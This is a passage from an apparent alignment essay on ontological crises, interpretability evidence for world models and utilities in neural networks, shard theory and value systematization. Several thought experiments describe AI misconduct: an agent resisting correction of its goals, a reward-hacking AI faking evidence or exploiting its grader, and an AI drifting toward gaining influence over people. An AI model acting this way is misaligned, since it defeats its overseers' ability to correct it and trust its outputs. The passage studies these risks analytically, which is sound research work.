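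The concepts that acquire value may not be the ones the programmers had in mind. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever a friend is happy and smiling, and an assessor values each thought by adding up the values of its concepts. If "happy" and "smiling" both start at 0 and always occur together, learning raises each to 0.5. A plan to force a smile from an unhappy friend is then worth 0.5, even though the agent never received a reward for a forced smile. Byrnes makes the same point about dishonesty. In the agent's experience, a penalty for lying may be indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. The world model may also have no concept that matches the reward, and at the start of training it has no concepts at all.

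Byrnes expects ontological crises in this kind of agent. His example is an AGI whose goal is to do what a particular person wants. The goal is clear while the AGI models the person as a single rational agent, but once it learns that the person has conflicting desires that depend on the context, it becomes unclear what the goal refers to. He also imagines an AGI that serves people well for seven years and then, with no warning to its designers, becomes convinced that everything is conscious and stops valuing human lives above rocks.

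Unlike the household robot's reward head, the assessors never stop learning, so later rewards could correct a bad translation. However, the assessors evaluate a plan before the agent carries it out, and the correction comes afterwards. The agent might also prevent the correction, because an agent that cares about the future has a reason to keep its current goals from changing. These are thought experiments about a system that nobody has built, and they depend on how the assessors would value an unfamiliar concept. Byrnes thinks they would value it by its resemblance to familiar concepts, which might preserve a goal or distort it.

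He also thinks it matters that developers of such an AGI would know where the world model and the value estimates are stored, even if they couldn't interpret either, because this affects how they could intervene. One reader objected that the labels are misleading, since the parts that choose and evaluate actions probably contain small world models of their own, and the main world model can come to encode values. MuZero partly supports the objection, because its rewards shape its whole world model and its policy network can play well without the search. But the labels would still help the household robot's developers, who have to know where the reward head is before they can refit it.

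## What has been found inside networks without labelled parts

Most trained networks have no reward head or dynamics network that a developer could point to. To find out whether such a network contains something like a world model or a utility function, researchers must examine its activations or draw inferences from its behaviour. Their results bear on the first three premises behind an ontological crisis, which concern the variables in a system's model, how its values depend on them, and how it makes choices.

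### Probing and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents the happiness of a character in a story. They run many stories through the model, record the activations at the end of each one, and train the probe to distinguish happy characters from unhappy ones. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. If there were only two activations and the probe had learned the weights (2, −1), a story with activations (1, 0.5) would score 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and one with activations (0, 1) would score −1. If positive scores go with happy characters in stories that weren't used in training, the activations carry information about happiness.

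However, the network might not use that information. A flexible probe might also be computing the answer from other details of the story. Researchers often check for this by training a second probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an unrelated network, to see whether it is as accurate.

Steering tests whether activations affect behaviour by adding a vector to them while the network is running and observing how the output changes. Adding the probe's weights to (0, 1) gives (2, 0), which scores 4, and the model might then continue an unhappy story as if the character were happy. A similar method copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes as expected, that pattern of activations can influence it, though the output may normally depend mostly on other parts of the network.

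### Game boards and orbits

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. So when a study reports that a network contains a world model, it matters what the researchers meant by the term.

Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022, is an early and influential example. They trained a network to predict the next move in records of Othello games, without ever showing it the board. Probes could still recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations for a square, the network's predictions changed as if the board had changed. This is good evidence that the network uses an internal representation of the board, but that representation covers only the board's current state. The experiment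 doesn't establish that the network predicts what a move will lead to.

A probe's results also depend on the researcher's choice of ontology. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that probes of Othello networks gave different results when researchers described the board in the standard way than when they inverted it according to whose turn it was. The two descriptions contain the same information, but a researcher who tried only one might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the network.

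Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how networks learn new tasks. They argue that a network that has learned a world model should generalise from a few examples in terms of that model's states. They gave each state a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small number of labelled examples, and looked at its answers to new inputs. A network that generalises by state should give the same answer to two inputs that lead to the same state.

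One of their test worlds is almost identical to de Blanc's corridor. The input is a list of moves along a line of five positions, starting at the left end. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end in position 2, so a network that tracks position should treat them alike. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always predicted legal moves. But it scored only 0.48 for treating move lists that end in the same position alike, on a scale where an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71.

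The networks seemed to group states that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained them to draw the Othello board, the networks often drew a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. In the corridor, full grouping of this kind would merge the three middle positions, and a goal such as "stand in the third cell" would have nothing to refer to. The network must still track the position somehow, or it couldn't detect when it had reached an end. A probe might therefore find a variable that plays little part in how the network generalises.

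The same paper tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned the law of gravity. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already represents the masses and distances. According to Newton, the force is

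F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't include distance at all, whereas doubling the distance should reduce the force to a quarter. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

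This is evidence against one kind of world model in one kind of network. The test measures what the network learns easily, so the activations might still contain the force in a form that further training didn't use. Vafa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a different type of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, and its title suggests that the answer involves inductive biases, the kinds of pattern that a network tends to learn. The result matters for the pointers problem because accurate predictions don't guarantee that a network has the variables people would use to explain them.

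### World models that can be recovered from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take a different approach and prove that some agents must have learned a predictive model. Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, for every goal of this kind. If so, anyone who can observe its choices can estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

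√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses a series of either-or goals for the agent. Suppose we want to know how often a delivery robot skids when it turns on ice. We give the robot a series of goals, each with a different number k. It can succeed by flashing its lights and then skidding on at most k of its next 100 turns on ice, or by sounding its horn and then skidding on more than k of them. The robot can't control the skids, so if it is competent, it chooses the option more likely to succeed. If it flashes its lights when k is 30 or more and sounds its horn when k is lower, the probability of a skid is about 30%.

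Longer goals make the estimate more precise. If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the maximum error is 0.068 when n is 101 and 0.034 when n is 401. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent can observe the whole state and get from any state to any other. It doesn't cover myopic agents, which pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are optimal.

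They also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't observe everything. This extension matters for the pointers problem because the original paper leaves open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables.

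In this theorem, "contains a world model" means that the agent's choices determine one. This is a stronger claim than decision theory's as-if descriptions make, because the recovered probabilities have to match the real environment. As-if descriptions can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. But Richens and colleagues say that the agent might not use the model to plan. A huge lookup table that listed a good action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem. The model's states are also those of the environment as the researcher describes it, and the agent might internally divide the world up differently.

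| Evidence | What "contains a world model" means |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Activations carry the current state of the board, and changing them changes the predicted moves |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent's choices are enough to calculate what each action is likely to do |
| Vafa and colleagues | The network learns new tasks in terms of the world's true state |

Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as completing a set of three results. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure derives a world model from a policy and its goals. Each needs two of the three, so behaviour alone can't show whether the walker who takes an umbrella thinks rain is likely or only hates getting wet. To separate a network's beliefs from its values without knowing either, researchers need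 evidence from inside the network.

### Plans in a network with no planner

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found such evidence in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no explicit world model, although its network can do several rounds of calculation before each move.

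The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better than ones trained on the raw picture of the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed after running into an obstacle. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of a level, the routes became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

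To see whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They then added the probes' vectors to the activations so that the network represented the agent as taking the longer route. Depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, the agent took the longer route in 90% to 99% of trials, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. Making it push a box along a longer route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

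So the agent uses a structure that represents the future as well as the present. This is closer to a modular agent's planner than anything in Othello-GPT. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one. The variables don't divide neatly into beliefs and values. "A box will leave this square to the left" is a prediction about the world, but it is true only because the agent intends to push the box.

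### Moving a goal, or moving a belief

The same ambiguity appears in a network that solves mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measurements of distance predicted which it would reach in 82% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71%. This suggests the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which it pursues.

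About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels. The researchers found 11 channels that were most active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from other mazes and looked at places where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. If the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, the network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same position, the move changed in only 11%.

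They could also steer the network by setting just one of its 32,768 activations to a high value, which often made it head for the corresponding part of the maze. But places far from the usual route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the actual cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the edit may have given the network a new destination, or it may have given it a false belief about where the cheese was and left its destination unchanged. In a modular agent, these would be changes to different parts. Here a single activation seems to serve as both destination and belief, and we can't tell from the experiment which description is better. The experiment does show that the network uses the channels, which an as-if description would not.

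### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in language models by asking the models about their preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

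They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A good fit across all the pairs means a single scale accounts for most of the choices.

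The preferences of larger models fitted a utility function better. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

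These results alone show only that the models choose as if they had a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from the models' activations. In larger models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The information is therefore available inside the network, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it.

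The way researchers ask about preferences may also create some of what they measure. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, cite a warning from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that the format of the questions substantially affects the results. For example, if researchers asked each question in both orders, a model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, and the fitted utilities would be equal even though the model had no view about the outcomes. A forced choice also gives a model no way to say that it can't rank two things, so incomplete preferences may look like indifference or a weak preference. Mazeika and colleagues ran robustness checks, and position bias alone could not produce a consistent ranking of hundreds of outcomes. But the consistency could still reflect how a model answers this type of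 question more than how it acts elsewhere.

### A direction for preference

Gilg and colleagues addressed part of this problem by asking models to choose between two tasks to carry out, instead of between two states of the world. They fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues, then trained linear probes to predict those utilities from the activations of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The correlation between predicted and fitted utilities for new tasks was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. For tasks on topics left out of training, it was 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on the activations of a separate text-encoding network did worse, so the content of the tasks didn't fully explain the correlations.

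The researchers call the probe's weights a preference vector. When they added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other, the probability of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs reduced it to about 1%, and a random vector had no effect. This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model's choices can depend on something like an internal utility. But the same technique had no comparable effect on Qwen. In both models, several unrelated directions predicted preferences, so the preference vector isn't *the* utility function, even in Gemma.

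The scores also depend on the character the model is playing. The probe scored harmless responses 4.52 points higher than harmful ones when Gemma acted as its usual helpful assistant, but it scored harmful responses 1.15 points higher when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The text-encoding network's scores did not reverse. A utility function that explained both sets of Gemma's scores would need the character as an input as well as the task. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that values depend only on how the system represents the world, unless we count "I am playing an evil character" as a fact about the world.

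The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues report that Lu, Song and Wang had found a single direction in another Qwen model that influenced judgements of both value and truth. One explanation is that these networks represent "good" and "true" in partly the same way. Another is that the models prefer to say true things, in which case the vector could still represent preference. If the first explanation is right, steering a model to change its values might also change its judgements about facts.

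Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that sounds similar but represents something else. They used conversations in which the model guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations just before the model satisfies the rule from those just after, then tested it on mathematics and programming. Steering the model along this direction made it more confident in its answers and less likely to go back and correct itself. Steering it the opposite way made it change its approach more often.

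This is "value" in the reinforcement learning sense of how well things are likely to go from here. It combines beliefs with values, so an estimate of 0.4 could mean a 40% chance of a result worth 1 or an 80% chance of one worth 0.5. Here the direction seems to track confidence, since raising it for one option in a question did not make the model choose that option more often. Anyone who mistook it for the model's utility function would be measuring the model's estimate of how well it was doing, and might conclude that the model valued easy tasks.

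### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method, the "Jacobian lens", that doesn't need a list of properties in advance. It estimates how a small change in the activations at some layer would affect the words the model produces, immediately and later in the text. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to find what the activations make the model more likely to say in general, rather than in one context. For example, if a small change along some direction raises the score of the word "done" by 3 points per unit on one prompt and 1 on another, the average effect is 2 points per unit.

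The lens produces a list of words for each point in the calculation. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other tests it produced words for a bug in some code and for the function of a protein. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the network's activity that the lens describes.

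These representations affect what the model does. According to a summary by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from the J-space undid most of the improvement.

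This is encouraging for the first premise, because a language model seems to have at least some variables that people can name and that it uses for many purposes. But Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and the basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Even those words are loose guides to the concepts, since "happy" might be the best available label for something closer to "smiling". The J-space also doesn't separate facts from values. The lens produces words that describe the situation, such as "fake", alongside words that suggest a reaction to it, such as "panic", and the method doesn't show which of them the model is acting for the sake of.

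### How the first three premises stand

The premise that predictions come from a model with identifiable variables is partly true. The Sokoban agent and Othello-GPT use variables that researchers can read and change, and an agent that is good at enough long-term goals must have learned what its actions do. But the variables may not be the ones people would choose. The orbit network predicts the motion of planets without anything that behaves like Newton's force of gravity, and the Othello networks tend to merge board positions that a human player would distinguish.

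The second premise, that values depend on those variables alone, is mostly untested. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to sentences rather than to states in the network's own model. Gilg and colleagues came closer by predicting utilities from activations, but those activations also reflect the character the model is playing and whether a statement is true. A direct test would vary the wording and context while holding fixed the outcome the network represents, and check whether the value stayed the same.

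The answer to whether these systems choose by consulting a value function differs between networks. Steering Gemma's preference vector controls its choices between tasks, and editing the maze network's channels partly controls where it goes, but the attempt to steer the larger Qwen model failed. Even in Gemma, the experiments show only that the vector can determine a choice, not that it normally does. None of these studies has changed what a network values while confirming that its beliefs stayed the same, which we would expect to be possible in a modular agent.

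## The argument that a trained system has no utility function to translate

De Blanc's procedure translates an agent's utility function into a new ontology. If training gives a network values of some other kind, there may be no utility function for it to translate. Shard theory is the best-known account of what those other values might be.

### Values as influences on decisions

The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory to explain how people acquire values. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced it as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. A shard is an influence on decisions, strengthened by past rewards and active only in certain contexts.

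*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The person's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations.

Suppose a policy has two shards. One adds 3 to the score for talking to a friend when he is in the room, and the other adds 2 to the score for working when there is unfinished work on the desk. The policy talks if both conditions hold and works if only the second does. It never assigns a number to a world in which the friend is happy and the work is unfinished. An observer could write an as-if utility function for the policy, but it would have to include what was in the room at each decision.

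### Why the reward need not express what people want

Many alignment plans have two steps. The first, outer alignment, is to find an objective that captures what people want. The second, inner alignment, is to get the AI to pursue that objective and nothing else. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner argues that both steps are unnecessary and that each may be harder than alignment itself.

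Turner's objection to the first step concerns what he calls robust grading. If an AI's only aim is to find plans that a grader rates highly, it has a reason to find plans that the grader overrates. Choosing the highest-rated plan tends to favor overrated ones even if the AI isn't trying to trick the grader. Suppose every plan is equally good, and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-rated of 10 plans will be overrated by about 1.5, and the highest-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2. An AI that understands the grader could also search directly for plans that the grader overrates.

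Turner illustrates the difference with two children. One wants to work hard and behave well, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. The mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates any plan that involves being near him slightly higher. As the second child gets better at predicting her ratings, he puts less effort into work and more into being near the teacher, while the first child keeps working.

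This resembles Wentworth's distinction between a person's utility and their estimate of it. But Wentworth looks for the variable that the estimate is about, so that someone can build an objective from it. Turner would rather train the value into the AI than write down an objective. He notes that researchers have failed to specify a safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a strawberry, and infers that the problem is the method more than the complexity of human values.

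Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though lifted paws aren't the goal. In another example, someone watches an AI through one-way glass and rewards it whenever it seems to reach a gold coin at the end of a maze. A convincing video of the AI touching the gold would earn the same reward. But if training produces an AI that simply goes to gold coins, it won't try to fake such a video, and the flaw in the reward does no harm.

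Turner made this case in an imagined dialogue with Evan Hubinger, who had helped define inner and outer alignment. Hubinger accepted his side of the dialogue as reasonable. In it, he grants the point but expects that the trainer would need more rewards in practice, to rule out silver coins and perhaps to discourage deception.

Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising his future reward. Past rewards helped form his values, but those values concern his friends. Turner concludes that human values arose without inner alignment to any objective, and counts this as about one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. Someone who had thought the two approaches equally promising would then give Turner's approach a probability of two-thirds. This modest estimate allows for AI systems learning differently from brains.

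### Which premises the argument denies

| Step in the argument | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| The training signal changes a network's computations, and the network need not pursue the signal | None of the five |
| Training produces many influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts | Values are a function of the model's variables alone; choices come from consulting that function |
| These influences develop together with the concepts they use | The model changes and the function doesn't |
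| People therefore don't have to write down an objective that is safe to maximise | None of the five |

The argument depends on the system having a model with identifiable variables, because a shard that favours approaching diamonds must respond to some internal representation of a diamond. It is also consistent with the AI's model differing from the person's.

If the steps are right, the kind of ontological crisis de Blanc describes can't occur, because it requires all of the first four premises. The pointers problem remains, because even if the woman with the scarf has shards instead of a utility function, those shards still concern her friend's happiness.

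Turner similarly describes the central difficulty of alignment as turning a signal, such as a reward whenever the AI makes us smile, into an AI that cares about making people happy. He doesn't think this reward is bound to fail, because it might strengthen some concern for people along with a concern for smiles. Under this argument, the trainer doesn't have to express happiness as an objective, but still has to tell whether the network has come to value people's happiness or only their smiles.

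### When a shard's concept changes

Turner describes a hypothetical training run that produces an AI that values diamonds. The network first learns to predict and to imitate people, which gives it a concept of a diamond. The trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. Turner expects this to connect the network's decisions to the concept it already has. Nobody has to define how pure a diamond must be. The more strongly the network represents a diamond nearby, the more strongly it favours approaching, so it heads for typical diamonds.

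Turner also explains why the concept might survive as the network learns more about the world. Whenever the diamond shard leads to a reward, training strengthens the computations responsible, including the use of that concept. A more advanced concept has little chance to replace it because the old one already leads to the reward. This is a reason to doubt that the model could change while the values remained tied to the old one, and it resembles the way rewards shape MuZero's latent state. This reinforcement lasts only while rewards keep arriving. After that, Turner expects a capable AI to protect the concept itself, since losing it would mean fewer diamonds.

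Turner nevertheless lists ontological change among the plan's open questions. Suppose the AI has thought of itself as a robot with a body and then discovers that it is a program running on many servers. The value it places on being near diamonds might then no longer become active, because "near" used to mean near the robot. Turner treats this as a question that more thought should resolve.

A shard would fail differently from de Blanc's utility function. Say the shard for being near diamonds adds 3 to some plans and a shard for gaining power adds 2 to others. If no situation registers as "near a diamond" any more, the first shard adds nothing, and the second determines what the AI does. Unlike de Blanc's agent, the AI can still evaluate every plan, but its behaviour changes because one of its values no longer affects the evaluation.

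A concept can also be too broad. One forum commenter imagined an AI that valued both diamonds and "Liemonds", a substitute that people don't want. The AI fills the universe with Liemonds and is satisfied. By its own standards, it has not been fooled, so its wish to protect its values would not prevent this.

### Whether this makes alignment easier

Forum reviewers disagreed about how much Turner's essay had achieved. One called it the most important post on shard theory because it explained what the theory implies for alignment research. Another found the chisel comparison useful but didn't know whether training was likely to produce a good AI that was neither inner nor outer aligned. A third accepted that robust grading is extremely hard and that loss functions only shape circuits, but thought this made alignment harder, because designers have even less control over an AI's goal if the loss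 doesn't determine it.

That last objection seems right about prediction. Turner himself doubts that researchers will have a precise theory of which training produces which values by the time they need one. He replies that inner alignment would require the same knowledge, because a network that pursued exactly the intended objective would also need a particular internal structure, and nobody has described how to train a network to have it.

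Another commenter worried that a network may contain many similar concepts. Almost any direction in which training pushed the value would then lead to some concept close to "diamond", and small errors in the rewards could gradually move the value from one concept to the next. The commenter compared this to a person whose political opinions shift with the surrounding culture without any inner conflict. If so, learning a more detailed model could make a value less stable by adding more similar concepts it could drift towards.

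The conflict between an AI and its grader may also return as a conflict between the AI and its programmer. Steven Byrnes argued that an AI may avoid plans that would fool its own values, but it decides what counts as fooling them, and a plan it considers clever may look like an exploit to the programmer. Turner replied that his writing had been unclear. He objects to an AI whose main or only aim is a high grade, but not to one that uses evaluations while pursuing something else.

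*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* disputes the training story itself, predicting that the AI would acquire goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or closeness to diamonds, rather than a goal about diamonds. Turner asked why these couldn't form in addition to a diamond shard. He agreed that getting the right shard to form is hard and that failing to do so was one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong, but he considers this a research question rather than a fatal flaw. The critique also objects that Turner said almost nothing about how reflection would affect the shards, except that the AI would notice it had them.

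### A planner that serves all the shards

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on alignment, has argued that something like a utility function could emerge from the shards. Early in training, a system has only habits that tend to earn reward in particular contexts and may fail elsewhere. When the system develops general planning, the planner needs a goal, and that goal must use concepts in the system's world model. Those concepts may not include what training rewards. Stone Age people, for example, had no concept of genetic fitness.

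A weighted sum of the shards would be a better guide than any single one. Ruthenis therefore suggested that training could build in an overriding drive to work out what the shards are collectively for and to pursue it. If the friendship shard rates an evening with the friend at 3 and the work shard rates it at −1, the planner rates it at 2 and can compare it with every other plan. The planner then chooses using a function of the world model's variables, so the second and third premises hold again. If the model's ontology changes, that function may need to be translated.

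Ruthenis later gave up part of this account. He still finds it plausible but convoluted, and he no longer sees why training would reliably produce a drive strong enough to override the original values.

Turner's diamond story also ends with a utility function, though he gives a different reason. He imagines an AI that passes up a brief chance to acquire 100 distant diamonds because other diamonds nearby have activated its shard for looking at diamonds. Acquiring the distant diamonds first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards would have better satisfied both this shard and its shard for acquiring diamonds. An AI that notices such losses has a reason to reorganise itself, and Turner expects that it will eventually combine its shards into a single utility function that applies in every situation.

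Turner and his critics therefore disagree less about whether an AI would end up resembling an expected-utility maximiser than about when that would happen and what its utility function would contain. Turner doesn't expect it until late in the AI's development. He also notes that theorems about rational choice don't determine what the utility function is about, so it could depend on how often the AI has to look at a cube in a blue room. He is 80% confident that it would be very hard to train an AI whose final utility function covered only familiar quantities such as diamonds or happy people.

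A weaker reply to shard theory doesn't require the AI to be organised around a goal. *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* predicts that the first artificial minds will be internally messy. If such a system can reliably force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, people can reasonably talk as though it had an objective, even before it has resolved that mess. This gives the system only an as-if utility function, which can't undergo an ontological crisis. But the reply is still a reason not to expect a system without a utility function to be harmless or easy to predict.

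### Value systematization

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, describes a more gradual route in *Value systematization*. He defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, from which many of those intuitions follow. Ngo compares this to physicists recognising Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

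A new set of values has to balance simplicity against preserving the old values, much as a scientific theory has to balance simplicity against fitting the data. Ngo calls the tendency to preserve old values conservatism. An AI that values obedience and human morality might combine them into the goal of doing what people would want in an idealised setting. One that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might combine those into the goal of gaining influence over people. The process could therefore be beneficial or harmful, and Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect.

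The opposite can also happen. If an AI values acquiring resources but its later training involves no resource except money, it may end up valuing only money. Ngo calls this value concretization.

Ngo relates both processes to known features of neural networks. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and it changes weights in small steps, which partly protects old values. When he wrote, he knew of no AI that had reorganised its beliefs in the explicit way that scientists do. The nearest example was grokking, in which a network's performance on new examples improves sharply long after its training loss has levelled off. It is a conjecture that values would behave the same way. Ngo also expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more.

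Ngo's most important point for ontological crises is that a value's simplicity depends on the agent's world model. If the model already has a concept of a sentient being, "the welfare of sentient beings" is a simple value. Without that concept, the agent would need a long list of creatures. A new concept can therefore make different values attractive even if every old concept survives. Ngo's agent may reorganise its values because it has found a simpler way to express them, whereas de Blanc's agent has to translate its utility function because the old inputs no longer exist.

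### Does a better world model drive the change?

In the discussion of Ngo's post, Ruthenis objected that Ngo had treated two processes as one: an ontological crisis, in which the agent learns that an old concept was wrong or unclear, and the movement of a value between levels of a model that stays the same. He imagined an agent that has a perfect world model and loves two people, Alice and Bob. It might work to improve the whole economy because that helps them. But the economy would remain a means of helping them, and the agent would have no reason to start caring about everyone.

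Ngo agreed about this agent but asked why such broader goals so often become valuable to people for their own sake. Ruthenis thought this happened because human values keep changing through the same learning process that formed them. Ngo thought a better explanation was that people have imperfect models and that broader values settle cases the old ones left unclear.

Ruthenis and Ngo tested the disagreement on an agent that wants a particular gear to turn once a minute. Ruthenis said that learning how the rest of the machine works would not change this value if the agent's model of the gear was already accurate. Ngo suggested ways the value could change. As the gear wears down and someone replaces its parts, the agent has to decide what counts as the same gear. Relativity makes both "turning" and "minute" depend on the observer. The agent might also realise that it cares about whichever gear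 drives the piston. Ruthenis treated changes in what counts as a gear or as turning as ontological crises. In the piston case, he thought, the agent had only discovered what it valued all along, like someone who corrects a friend's bank account number before sending money.

Ruthenis distinguished a change forced by new facts from one that comes from a preference for simplicity. He accepted that the second kind happens, but only if the preference is strong enough to override the values it would simplify, and he pointed out that having no values at all would be simplest.

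They also disagreed about whether conflicting rules already amount to a utility function. Ruthenis proposed treating each rule as a set of probabilities for actions and converting these into utilities, so that the difference in utility between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a rule against lying makes someone tell the truth 99% of the time. Under that rule, the utility of telling the truth is higher than that of lying by ln(99/1), or about 4.6. If a rule against betraying friends makes the same person keep a secret 98% of the time, the utility of keeping it is higher by about 3.9. When keeping the secret requires a lie, telling the truth has the higher total utility by about 0.7, and the person does so about 67% of the time. If the rule against betrayal made the person keep the secret 99.5% of the time instead of 98%, the person would lie about 67%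 of the time.

Ngo was unconvinced because the sum always gives an answer, even in conflicts that he thought the rules themselves left undefined. In a conflict, that answer depends heavily on numbers that make almost no difference the rest of the time.

Other commenters questioned whether an agent has to fix this. One asked why it couldn't follow whichever value felt stronger at the moment, as people often do. Another compared moral judgement to chess, where beginners learn fixed values for the pieces, while experts learn so many exceptions that a piece's worth depends on the rest of the board. An agent could resolve its conflicts the same way, by adding exceptions, and never arrive at a simple utility function.

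### Present systems and systems that reflect

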